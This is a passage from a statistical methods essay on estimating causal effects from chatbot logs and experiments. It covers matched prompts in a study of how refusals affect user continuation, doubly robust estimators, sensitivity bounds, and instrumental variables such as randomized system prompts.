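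Comparisons within families are also less precise. Brumpton and colleagues found standard errors 23% to 71% larger than in the ordinary analysis of the same people, so equal precision would take 1.5 to 2.9 times as many people. They recommend using the sibling estimate where the two analyses disagree and the ordinary one otherwise. For the invented lists, the estimates of 22 and 6 points are far enough apart to choose the paired one. With fewer discordant pairs, the two could look compatible only because the paired estimate was imprecise, and the naive one would then be a bad choice.

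Sibling studies assume that siblings don't influence each other, for example by imitating each other or trying to be different. The corresponding assumption here is that one response doesn't affect how the user judges another. This holds automatically when one of the responses is never shown to the user, but it may not hold when responses are shown side by side. Neither kind of comparison guarantees exclusion.

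A test from genetics can also be adapted for services that record only approvals. The transmission disequilibrium test takes families in which a child has a disease and counts how often parents with two different versions of a gene passed on each version. It leaves out parents with two identical copies, which correspond to tied pairs. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* shows that this is a valid test of causation even though every child in the sample is affected. The equivalent here is to count how many approved responses from discordant pairs had the feature. Athey and colleagues warn that comparing approved responses with their unshown alternatives gives a biased estimate, and the comparison cannot recover the difference of 6 points. But if each response in a pair was equally likely to be shown and the feature has no effect, approvals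 should divide evenly between responses with and without it. In the worked example, 124 approved responses had a list and 112 did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ratio of these counts, 1.11, estimates the approval rate with a list divided by the rate without one.

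## Matching near-identical prompts when the alternative response was not logged

Most existing chat logs contain only the response each user saw. In a large log, though, many people send nearly the same prompt, so the response one user got can stand in for the alternative another might have got. Kireyev (2026) used this method in *RAW* (Refusal Aversion in the Wild) to estimate whether users leave when a chatbot refuses a request. Refusals suit the method because the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same borderline request. For example, a request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another appeared word for word in ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once.

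The data cover 15 models and 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev analysed each of the 19 combinations of model and collection, or cells, separately.

### Finding comparable prompts

For each conversation, Kireyev recorded three things:

- T is 1 if the model's first response was a refusal, according to a language model that labelled the responses.
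- Y is 1 if the user then sent another message.
- X describes the prompt. It consists of an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

The analysis leaves out prompts with a risk score of 0.01 or less, where refusals are rare.

The simplest way to use these data is to pair each refused prompt with an answered one that has a similar embedding and risk score, then compare how often the two groups of users continued. Close matches can be scarce. The model Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky prompts, but this procedure found only 61 pairs. Matching on the risk score alone produced many more pairs, but one of them joined a request for Python code to "destroy world" with an exam question about the facial nerve. For Vicuna-13b's risky prompts, the estimated effect of a refusal on the share of users who continued was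 −19.2 percentage points when matching on the score alone, and −1.6 when the embeddings also had to match.

### The doubly robust estimate

Kireyev's main estimates use every conversation and rely on two predictions instead of matched pairs. The propensity e(X) is the predicted chance that the language model refuses a prompt like X. The outcome model m₀(X) predicts how likely the user is to continue if the language model answers. Kireyev trains both on four fifths of the conversations and applies them to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no conversation influences its own prediction.

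An invented example shows how the predictions work together.

| Prompts | Conversations | Refused | Users who continue if refused | Users who continue if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 400 | 20% | 30% |
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 48% | 50% |

Overall, 25.6% of refused users continue, compared with 46% of the others, a raw gap of 20.4 points. But a refusal lowers the continuation rate by only 10 points on risky prompts and 2 on mild ones. The average reduction across the 500 refused conversations is 8.4 points ((400 × 10 + 100 × 2) / 500). The other 12 points of the raw gap arise because most refusals are of risky prompts, and users who send those tend to leave even without a refusal.

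With N₁ as the number of refusals, the estimated effect on the refused conversations is

(1/N₁) × [ Σ over refused (Y − m₀(X)) − Σ over answered (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) × (Y − m₀(X)) ]

Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts 46% for every prompt. The first sum then gives 25.6 − 46 = −20.4 points. The second sum corrects this error. It weights each answered conversation by 4 if the prompt was risky (0.8/0.2) and by 0.25 if it was mild (0.2/0.8), so that the answered prompts have the same mix of risky and mild as the refused ones. With these weights, 34% of answered users continue, which is 12 points below the prediction. Subtracting −12 from −20.4 gives the correct −8.4 points.

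If the outcome model is right instead, its errors on answered conversations average zero for each kind of prompt, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. The estimate is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) warns that this protection can fail when the weights are very large.

Kireyev's stated target is the effect on refused conversations, but the formula in the paper's main text is the one for the average effect over all conversations:

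m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T(Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Here m₁(X) predicts whether the user continues after a refusal. In the invented example, this formula would give −6 points instead of −8.4, because half of all prompts are mild but only a fifth of the refused ones are. One appendix also gives this formula for the main estimates. Another applies the formula for refused conversations to a real conversation and reproduces the published estimate for its cell, −13.39 points. The published figures therefore probably describe refused conversations, and the formula in the main text is probably a mistake in the write-up.

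The two targets also need different data. The average effect over all conversations includes the effect of refusing prompts that the model almost never refuses, and the log contains little evidence about that effect. For the effect on refused conversations, *A framework for causal inference* (2020) explains that the chance of refusal may be zero for some prompts, as long as it stays clearly below one.

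### Results and missing overlap

Thirteen of the 19 cells had at least 500 refusals and met Kireyev's limits on precision. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o on risky prompts) to 17.4 percentage points (the March 2023 version of GPT-4). In the other six, the data were compatible with no effect. Six of the seven drops remained significant when a different classifier labelled the refusals, though this check did not account for repeated users.

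Adjusting for the prompt often changed the answer a great deal:

| Cell | Raw gap, in points | Adjusted estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b | −21 | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, risky prompts | +2 | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts | +13 | +8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | −16 | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

Koala-13b resembles the invented example, since most of its raw gap came from the kinds of prompts it refused. Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat from the 13. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. An answered prompt with a 90% chance of refusal gets a weight of 9, and one with a 98% chance, the highest value Kireyev allowed, gets a weight of 49. The estimate then depends on a few unusual answers and on the outcome model's predictions for prompts that Llama-2-13b-chat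 almost never answers. Keeping only prompts with a predicted chance between 10% and 90% changed the estimate from −24.5 to −18.0. More conversations of the same kind would help little, because few of them would add answers to the prompts it usually refuses.

Even in the better cells, the evidence comes mainly from borderline requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each, at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, only 13% to 24% of the prompts got different verdicts across the five runs. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm met Larsen's threshold for instability. Natural variation in refusals may therefore provide plenty of evidence about requests for copyrighted text but almost none about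 requests involving self-harm.

### Continuing is not the same as approving

A user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied. Kireyev had a language model classify what users wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Users who seem to leave may also be trying again, because the analysis counts anyone who starts a new conversation as having left. Many users were clearly sending the same prompt more than once, since both prompts came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs in the three largest cells of risky prompts.

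Retrying probably explains the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other cell. An empty message makes the model respond again, and the second response often contained what the model had just refused to produce. Kireyev also points out that 78% of the non-empty messages were retries or attempts to pressure the model, but this doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo differs, because the average across all 13 cells is also 78%. Requiring the two prompts in each matched pair to come from different users reduced the estimate from 7.0 points to 1.9. That fits the explanation, although the new pairs were less similar, and the same requirement moved one GPT-4 Turbo estimate from −11.9 to −27.6.

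Using ratings as the outcome would change the calculation little. Y would be the rating, and m₀ would predict the rating an answer would have received. But the result would mean something quite different, because an angry retry would no longer count in favour of refusing, and a user who left because the answer was complete would no longer count against answering. The drawback is that most users never leave a rating, and refusals may change which users do.

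The same calculation can also test whether a reward model penalizes refusals more than users do. This would require running it twice on the same rated conversations, once with the ratings as Y and once with the reward model's scores converted to the rating scale. Both results would be bundled effects that include the effect of the refusals' wording. In one GPT-4 Turbo cell, short refusals lowered ratings by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

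### Hidden differences between prompts

RAW adjusts for observed differences instead of using an instrument, such as a coin toss that changes the system prompt. Kireyev compares refused conversations with answered ones and relies on X to account for every difference that matters. But the log doesn't show which refusals were due to chance and which to a difference in wording. For example, Kireyev's procedure paired two prompts with a similarity of 0.90 out of 1. One asked for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the other asked for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The model refused only the first.

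Confounding can arise in fewer ways here than in most observational studies. At the start of a conversation, the prompt is the model's only information about the user's patience or mood, so its full text should contain most of what could affect both the refusal and the user's next step. But the embedding compresses that text and can lose details. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) shows that matching on a propensity estimated from text is generally biased unless that estimate determines the true propensity. For example, a phrase common in attempts to get round safety rules might barely change the embedding but make the model more likely to refuse. If the people who use that phrase are unusually persistent, refusals would appear to keep users in the conversation.

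Differences outside the prompt can matter too. LMSYS let users change the temperature and didn't record their choices. In one WildChat cell, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 25.4% within four months, but adding the date to X changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points in the three cells where Kireyev tried it.

### Rosenbaum's sensitivity bound

An analyst can't rule out hidden differences between matched prompts, but can calculate how large they would have to be to explain a result. Paul Rosenbaum introduced a method for this in 1987. Without hidden differences, each prompt in a matched pair with one refusal was equally likely to be the refused one. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could make one prompt's odds of refusal exceed the other's. The chance that a given prompt in the pair was the refused one then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

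Suppose that in 100 pairs exactly one of the two users continued, and that in 70 of them it was the one who got an answer. The split comes from a worked example in Wilson (2026), *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, and the refusals are invented. If refusals affect nobody, one user in each pair would have continued and the other would have left regardless of the response. In the worst case, the hidden difference gives the refusal a probability of Γ/(1 + Γ) of going to the user who was leaving anyway, in every pair. The p-value is then the probability of at least 70 successes in 100 trials with that success rate.

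| Γ | Success rate in the worst case | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 |

The result therefore stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ is slightly above 1.6. According to a formula in lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a hidden trait could produce a Γ of 1.6 by multiplying both the odds of refusal and the odds of leaving by about 2.85. An unusual phrase in a prompt could plausibly do that. The notes also analyse a study of smoking and lung cancer. In 122 of the study's pairs, only one person had cancer, and in 110 of those pairs that person was the smoker. That result remains significant until Γ reaches about 5.5.

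Rejecting the claim that refusals affect nobody doesn't prove that refusals drive away more users than they keep. Some users may stay because of a refusal, as some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's users may have done. Wilson's test for a net effect gives a p-value of 0.012 for the full example behind the 70 and 30, which is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.00004.

Kireyev reports that six of the 13 cells remain significant at a Γ above 3. The bounds apply to the matched pairs, not to the doubly robust estimates, which makes this result less reassuring. Three of the six cells meet that threshold only when prompts are matched on the risk score alone, a method that paired a prompt about computer code with one about the facial nerve. Two of those three, Koala-13b and GPT-4o mini on general traffic, have doubly robust estimates compatible with zero. The evidence is stronger for the March 2023 GPT-4,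 the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on general traffic, which also meet the threshold when the embeddings have to match.

Γ also describes the worst pair in the data. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out that the true Γ is infinite if even one pair contains somebody certain to be treated. Prompts that a model always refuses would make Γ infinite in this way, so an analyst should remove them before matching.

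### Repeated users

Some people send a chatbot hundreds of prompts, and one person's conversations resemble each other. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found in about 140,000 chatbot sessions that users' habits form early and then change little. A user's tenth conversation therefore adds less information than a new user's first. If everyone has m conversations and any two of a person's outcomes have correlation ρ, the standard error of an average is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the conversations were independent. With ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, it nearly doubles.

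Kireyev allowed for this by clustering, which treats all conversations from one internet address as a single unit when calculating the standard error. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where 93% of conversations came from addresses that had more than one conversation, clustering widened the interval from [−14.6, −12.2] to [−19.7, −7.1]. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard error grew 6.55-fold, so the 29,936 conversations held about as much information as 700 independent ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo users had only three conversations each on average. If every user had exactly three, the standard error could have grown by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, so a few very active users must account for most of the uncertainty.

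Without clustering, nine cells would have shown significant drops and GPT-3.5 Turbo a significant rise. Some intervals may still be too narrow even with clustering, because LMSYS doesn't identify users. Kireyev could only group near-identical prompts there, which doesn't link one person's prompts on different subjects. Kireyev also chose the 13 cells by requiring their unclustered intervals to be at most 12 points wide, and four exceed that limit after clustering. Clustering corrects only the standard error, so it can't remove a bias caused by users who resend a prompt until it works.

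### When to rerun the model instead

If the original model is still available, replaying each logged prompt is usually better than matching it to a similar one, because replaying doesn't depend on an embedding capturing what the model responded to. Athey and colleagues note that replaying requires saving the prompt and its context, but not modelling how they lead to a response. It also identifies prompts that the model always refuses, for which a fitted propensity is only a guess. Replaying each of 30,000 prompts twenty times would produce 600,000 responses. Labelling them at Kireyev's price of $0.30 per 1,000 would cost $180, plus the cost of generating them.

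Matching is more useful when nobody can replay the logs faithfully, which may be true of both datasets in RAW. Replaying WildChat depends on OpenAI keeping its old models running, and LMSYS does not include the temperatures that users chose.

A small number of replays can show whether matching has worked. Suppose a researcher reruns both prompts in a sample of matched pairs, and the model refuses the originally refused prompts 80% of the time and the originally answered ones 50% of the time. The odds of refusal are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so they differ by a factor of about 4. If a result stops being significant at a Γ of 1.6, the researcher would need better matches before relying on it.

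## Using randomly assigned models, prompts and settings as instruments

Matched prompts may still differ in ways an analyst can't see. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines which kind of response each user gets. AI companies often assign users at random to different models, system prompts or settings to see which version works best. An analyst can use this assignment as an instrument for a feature that differs between the versions. Athey and colleagues give the example of changing a system prompt to promote friendliness, which makes responses friendlier on average but not in every conversation. If the change affects ratings only through friendliness, the Wald ratio gives the effect of friendliness on ratings.

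### Candidate instruments

Most of the available sources of variation satisfy relevance and independence fairly easily. Exclusion is much harder.

| Source of variation | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assigned in a public arena | Strong for many features, because models differ in style | Holds if the site picks the models at random | Fails for almost any single feature, because models also differ in accuracy and much else |
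| Randomized system prompt | Strong if the model follows the instruction | Holds by design | Plausible only for narrow instructions, which may still change the content |
| New version released to some users first | Strong if the versions differ in style | Holds if the company picks the early users at random | Fails for the same reason as in an arena |
| Temperature | Probably weak for length and layout | Holds if the operator randomizes it, but not if users set it | Doubtful, because temperature can also affect accuracy |
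| Length limit | Strong for length | Holds if the operator randomizes it | Fails if the limit cuts answers off mid-sentence |
| Server congestion | Strong for response time | Doubtful, because busy periods may bring different users | Fails if congestion also changes the responses |

A public arena is a website where visitors compare responses from different models. Arenas usually pick the models at random. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed data from one arena, compar:IA, where visitors had chosen the models themselves in 26% of cases. An analyst using the model as an instrument would have to leave those cases out.

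If a company gives a new model version to a random group of users a month early, the analyst can compare them with the other users during that month. If everyone switches on the same day, the analyst can only compare the periods before and after the switch, and that comparison also includes the effect of anything else that changed, such as the start of a school term.

One way to check independence is to test whether the instrument predicts something it can't have affected. *Worth the Wait?* used server congestion as an instrument for response time and checked whether congestion was related to what users had written. In WildChat, users sent shorter messages when the servers were busier, even after adjusting for the date and the hour of the week. The share of users in the United States was also 5.1 percentage points lower for each unit of log congestion. Comparing only responses from the same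 clock hour eliminated the difference in message length and reduced the difference in location to 2.3 points, still slightly more than chance would easily explain. In compar:IA, models wrote less reasoning when congestion was higher, so some of the apparent effect of response time could be an effect of the reasoning.

System-prompt experiments pass this kind of check by design, but they often change more than the intended feature. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its answers to the user. These changes also affected the answers' length and readability. When the analysis adjusted for them, some of the effects became statistically insignificant. But the adjustment couldn't separate the effects of length and readability from those of warmth and tailoring, because the experiment had changed all four.

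### A randomized instruction to be concise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat service has 12,000 rated conversations and that a coin toss added "be concise" to the system prompt in about half of them. The service has also converted its reward model's scores into predicted approval rates. Compared with the other conversations, those with the instruction had:

- responses that were 120 words shorter on average, with a standard error of 6
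- an approval rate 1.2 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.9
- a predicted approval rate 5 points lower, with a negligible standard error

Dividing the change in approval by the change in length gives −1.2 / −120, or 1.0 point per 100 words (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 2.5). For the reward model, the same calculation gives −5 / −120, or about 4.2 points per 100 words.

The interval for people includes zero, so these data don't show that users care about length. They also don't rule out an effect of 2 points per 100 words, which could matter to a developer. But the reward model's figure is well above the interval. The two changes in approval differ by 3.8 points, more than four times the difference's standard error of about 0.9.

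This gap is evidence that the reward model overestimates how much approval the service would lose by adding the instruction. This conclusion assumes that the instruction doesn't affect who leaves a rating. It doesn't require the exclusion restriction, because the comparison covers everything the instruction changed.

Attributing the gap to length does require exclusion. An instruction to be concise may also remove examples, warnings and repetition. Suppose that users' approval falls by 5 points because the answers are shorter, as the reward model predicts, but rises by 3.8 points because they are more direct. If directness doesn't affect the reward model's score, the total changes are −1.2 for users and −5 for the reward model, the same as in the experiment. The reward model would then weight length correctly, and reducing that weight would introduce an error.

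Rewriting responses can answer this question for the reward model but not for users. If a researcher shortens responses without making them more direct and the predicted approval still falls by about 4.2 points per 100 words, the reward model is responding to length. Testing whether users react the same way would require other instruments that change length along with a different set of features, or with no other features.

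### Two-stage least squares

Statistical software usually estimates such effects by two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts the feature from the instrument Z and any recorded characteristics W, such as the type of prompt. The second stage uses the prediction in place of the feature itself:

length = a + τZ + bW + v

approval = c + β × (predicted length) + dW + e

Suppose there are no recorded characteristics and responses average 420 words without the instruction and 300 with it. Every conversation then has a predicted length of either 420 or 300, whatever its real length. If the approval rates at those predicted lengths are 62.0% and 60.8%, the line through the two points rises by 1.2 percentage points over 120 words, which is the Wald ratio again. Predicted length varies only with the coin toss, so it avoids the confounding that affects real length.

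The two-stage version is more useful when an analyst wants to control for the type of prompt, which removes some of the noise in the ratings, or to combine several instruments, such as five different system prompts, into one estimate. Running the two regressions by hand gives the wrong standard error, because the second regression treats the predicted lengths as measured lengths.

Hartford, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Deep IV* (2017) that the method makes the strong assumptions that the effect is linear and the same for everybody.

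### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely changes the feature gives a biased estimate even if it meets the other two conditions. By chance, one group will have slightly more tutorial prompts than the other, and so slightly longer responses and more generous users. This hardly matters if the instrument has a large effect on length. But when the effect is close to zero, most of the difference in length between the groups comes from chance imbalances like this one, and the estimate reproduces the confounding that the instrument was meant to remove.

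The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F-statistic. For a single instrument, it is the square of the ratio of the instrument's effect on the feature to that effect's standard error, here (120 / 6)² = 400. Yao and colleagues give the common rule of thumb that an F below 10 indicates a weak instrument. Their approximate bias formulas imply that when the instruments explain little of the variation in the feature, about 1/F of the bias of a plain regression remains, which is 10% at an F of 10 and 0.25% at an F of 400.

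A strong instrument doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In the concise-prompt experiment, the standard error of the prompt's effect on length is 5% of the effect, but the interval for the human slope is 3 points wide. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the ratings.

Anderson–Rubin intervals remain valid no matter how weak the instrument is. To test a possible slope β, the analyst subtracts β × length from each user's approval. If β is the true slope, this removes the effect of length, and the average of what remains should be the same in both groups. The interval contains every β for which the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the Anderson–Rubin interval for the concise-prompt experiment is −0.5 to 2.5, the same as with the usual method.

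With a weak instrument, the two methods can give very different intervals. Suppose that raising the temperature shortens responses by only 9 words, again with a standard error of 6, and lowers approval by 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The estimate is still 1.0 point per 100 words, but F is only 2.25. The usual formula gives an interval from about −19 to 21. The Anderson–Rubin interval contains every possible slope, because the true effect of temperature on length could be zero, and then the experiment couldn't measure how length affects approval.

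### Local average effects

A model may ignore an instruction to be concise when a question is hard. Similarly, *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial that offers a drug to randomly chosen patients, some of whom don't take it, perhaps because it causes discomfort. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would reintroduce confounding, so the analyst has to compare those who were offered it with those who weren't. Likewise, the analyst has to compare conversations by their assigned system prompt, not by response length.

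The result then describes only the cases that the assignment changed. Yao and colleagues divide the population into four types. Applied to prompts, with a response of under 200 words as the feature, they are:

- **Compliers** get a short response only with the instruction.
- **Always-takers** get a short response either way.
- **Never-takers** get a long response either way.
- **Defiers** get a short response only without the instruction.

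Monotonicity is the assumption that the instrument changes the feature in the same direction for everyone it affects, which means there are no defiers. The Wald ratio is then the average effect among compliers, which economists call the local average treatment effect.

Defiers can make the result misleading. Suppose half of all prompts are compliers, for which a short response raises approval by 2 points, and a tenth are defiers, for which it raises approval by 10 points. The instruction then changes overall approval by 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, so the Wald ratio is zero even though short responses raise approval in both groups. Defiers could occur here because a model told to be concise might replace a one-word answer with a full sentence, or add a summary to a long answer without cutting anything.

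Epidemiologists can't tell which type a person is, because they see each person with only one version of a gene. But an AI researcher can run each prompt many times under both system prompts and compare how often the responses are short. If the instruction makes short responses rarer for some kinds of prompt, the researcher can analyse those prompts separately. The same runs also show which prompts the local average effect describes.

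For a feature that varies by degree, the estimate weights each prompt by how much the instrument changes the feature. Suppose half of the conversations in the concise-prompt experiment are about programming and the other half are factual questions. The instruction shortens programming answers by 200 words and factual ones by 40, an average of 120. Each extra 100 words raises approval by 1.4 points for programming answers but lowers it by 1.0 for factual ones. Approval therefore falls by 2.8 points for programming and rises by 0.4 for factual questions, an average fall of 1.2. Dividing 1.2 points by 120 words gives the slope found earlier, 1.0 point per 100 words, whereas the average slope with equal weights is 0.2.

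*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length counted for less in the ratings of people who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. An experiment that mainly shortens the answers of people who like detail will therefore find a larger effect of length than one that mainly shortens other people's answers.

This weighting can't explain the gap between users and the reward model in the concise-prompt experiment, because both slopes come from the same conversations, weighted the same way. It could explain a gap between a human slope from one service and a reward-model slope from a public test set.

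### Estimating the two effects from separate samples

In a two-sample design, the researcher measures the instruction's effect on length in newly generated responses to users' prompts, and its effect on approval in a smaller rated sample. The rated sample must include each user's system prompt and whether they approved, but not the text of the responses. The researcher can therefore use this design when a company shares approval rates but keeps conversations private.

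The large sample of generated text also removes most of the bias from weak instruments. A weak instrument biases the estimate towards zero when the analyst measures the feature and human-judged quality in separate samples, but towards the confounded result when both are measured in a single sample. Yao and colleagues' formulas imply that, with separate samples, the estimate shrinks by a proportion of about 1/F, where F is calculated in the sample used to measure the feature. Generating more text raises F and can make the shrinkage negligible.

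Generating more responses can't make up for having too few ratings. With a hundred times as many responses, the standard error of the 120-word effect would fall from 6 words to 0.6, but the interval for the human slope would still run from about −0.5 to 2.5. For the temperature change that shortens responses by 9 words, the standard error of the slope would be about 10 points per 100 words even if the researcher knew the 9-word effect exactly. Matching the concise-prompt experiment's precision would take about 178 times as many ratings, or more than 2 million.

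The design also assumes that the two samples are alike. Yao and colleagues require three things to be the same in both: the instrument's effect on the feature, the feature's effect on the outcome, and the distribution of everything else that influences the feature or the outcome. Both samples should therefore use the same mix of prompts, model version and settings. Suppose the researcher instead generates responses to prompts from a public test set, and the instruction shortens those by 200 words. Dividing the users' 1.2 points by 200 words gives 0.6 points per 100 words instead of 1.0. If the service has kept the rated responses, the researcher can check whether the instruction shortened them by the same amount as the generated ones.

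A researcher can also choose an instrument cheaply by generating text before paying for any ratings. They can try twenty wordings of the instruction, measure how each one affects length, examples, warnings and factual claims, and collect ratings only for the wording that changes length the most and the other features the least.

### When users choose the model

Most logs don't come from an experiment. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a service that sends harder prompts to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse than it is. Users who pick their own model create a similar problem. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly.

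An invented example shows how serious this can be. Equal numbers of two kinds of reader rate two models out of 100:

| | Concise model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who prefer concise answers | 60 | 40 |
| Readers who prefer detail | 75 | 80 |

With random assignment, the concise model averages 67.5 and the detailed one 60. If 90% of readers instead pick the model that suits them, the logged averages are 61.5 for the concise model and 76 for the detailed one. The detailed model wrongly appears better because the readers who like detail also rate more generously.

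Jin and Syrgkanis propose repairing this with a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with responses generated by rerunning every model on stored prompts. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating that response m to prompt x would receive in the experiment. The value of model a on prompt x is then

q(x, a) = average of r*(x, m) over the responses m that model a generates for x

In the experiment, the user's tastes don't affect which model they get or, provided that the model has no information about the user beyond the prompt, what it writes. A given response is therefore no more likely to reach people who like it than people who don't, so its average rating isn't biased by who received it. Rerunning the models shows how often each would produce such responses. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to determine the value of each model. Adding the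 log can make the estimates more precise.

The proof assumes that a model affects the rating only through its response. This assumption would fail if users could see the model's name or if one model were noticeably slower. The rerun responses must also resemble ones the experiment covered, and the users in the experiment must judge a given response as other users would. The method covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's tastes influence what they write next, and therefore how the model replies.

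Since almost no response occurs twice, r* has to come from a model trained to predict the experimental ratings, in effect a small reward model. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of training it. One used only the experiment, which avoids confounding but leaves few ratings to learn from. Another used only the log, which has plenty of ratings but is confounded. The other four combined them, for example by training on the log and then using the experiment to correct the predictions. None was best in every test, and the ranking depended on how many experimental ratings were available and how closely the patterns in the log matched the ratings of interest.

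Randomly assigning models doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. The experiment shows which model people prefer, but not which features of its responses cause that preference.

### Published uses and proposals

The closest large-scale precedent comes from search advertising. Ads at the top of a results page get more clicks, partly because search engines put the most relevant ads there. Hartford and colleagues used experiments at the search engine Bing that had randomly assigned pairs of advertisers and search queries to different scoring algorithms. Each algorithm ranked the ads somewhat differently, so they could use the identity of the experiment as an instrument for an ad's position. In more than 20 million observations, the estimated drop in clicks from moving an ad from first to second place was 70% with a plain regression and 12% with the instrument.

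Hartford and colleagues replaced both stages of two-stage least squares with neural networks. The first network predicts the distribution of positions for each experiment and query. The second learns how clicks depend on position by fitting its predictions, averaged over that distribution, to the observed clicks. The estimated effect can therefore differ between cases. For example, when a search named the advertiser's brand, position affected clicks more for small websites than for large ones.

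An algorithm that scores ads differently may also change which other ads appear on the page, which could affect clicks directly. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) instead used an experiment on bidding, which changes an ad's position without changing its predicted relevance. Its conclusion applies only to campaigns whose position the experiment strongly affected, because the method estimates a local average effect. In a comparable chatbot experiment, the interface would show the same words as bullet points to some users and as running text to others.

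Proposals for reward models are less developed. Frauen and colleagues cite an instrumental-variable framework by Xia and colleagues (2024) for removing confounding during alignment, the stage of training that fits a model to human preferences. The framework is meant to improve training, not to test whether people care about a particular feature.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to such a test. Fokoué proposes randomly assigning response templates that constrain the format of a response independently of its content, and using them as an instrument for the quality of the response. The estimate would be

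effect of quality = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Z is the template, D the quality of the response and Y the human preference. This is a general form of the Wald ratio. The proposal comes without data, and it has a basic difficulty. If people care about format, as they seem to when an answer suits a list, the template affects their preferences directly and exclusion fails. If the template really leaves the content alone, it can't change the quality of the content either, so relevance fails.

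The same templates would make a much better instrument for format, because a template that changes the layout but not the content has no obvious way to affect ratings except through format. Dividing the template's effect on ratings by its effect on the share of responses with lists would estimate how much lists affect people's ratings. Scoring the same responses with a reward model would then show whether the model gives lists too much weight.

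## When the source of variation changes several features at once

A different model, a new system prompt or a new sample usually changes a response's length, tone, examples and accuracy together, whereas a template may change only its layout. Geneticists face a similar problem, called pleiotropy, when one gene affects several traits, and they have several methods that correct for it under certain assumptions. Those assumptions are plausible for genes in different parts of the genome but much less so for AI models, because whatever makes one model more verbose than another may also make it better.

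### Separate routes to the rating

Pleiotropy biases an estimate only when the instrument affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the cause being studied. Suppose a genetic variant raises body weight, and the extra weight raises blood pressure, which damages the heart. That damage is part of the effect of weight, so counting it causes no bias. This is called vertical pleiotropy. But if the variant also raises blood pressure through the kidneys, whatever the person weighs, the Wald ratio wrongly includes the resulting damage in the effect of weight. This is called horizontal pleiotropy.

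The causal path from a feature of a chatbot's response to its rating runs mostly through the reader's reaction. For example, bullet points may help users find the answer faster, which may raise their ratings, and this counts as part of the effect of bullet points. If the instruction to use bullet points also makes the model leave out caveats, the missing caveats are a separate route from the instruction to the rating. Other features of the text are rarely on the path. Length, for instance, doesn't cause a response to contain a worked example, because the example is part of what makes the response long.

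Unlike the isolated effect, the bundled effect includes the effects of accompanying features, but an instrument can still give a wrong estimate of it by changing those features in unusual proportions. In the earlier invented case, long responses contained a worked example 40 percentage points more often than short ones, which gave length a bundled effect of 0.2 points. If an instruction to write at length mostly produces padding, and the responses it lengthens become only 10 percentage points more likely to contain a worked example, the Wald ratio is 0.05, which matches neither the bundled effect nor the isolated effect of zero.

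### Combining several instruments

With one instrument, nothing in the estimate reveals a separate route. With several, the Wald ratios may disagree. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, describe each instrument j by the equation

Γⱼ = βγⱼ + αⱼ

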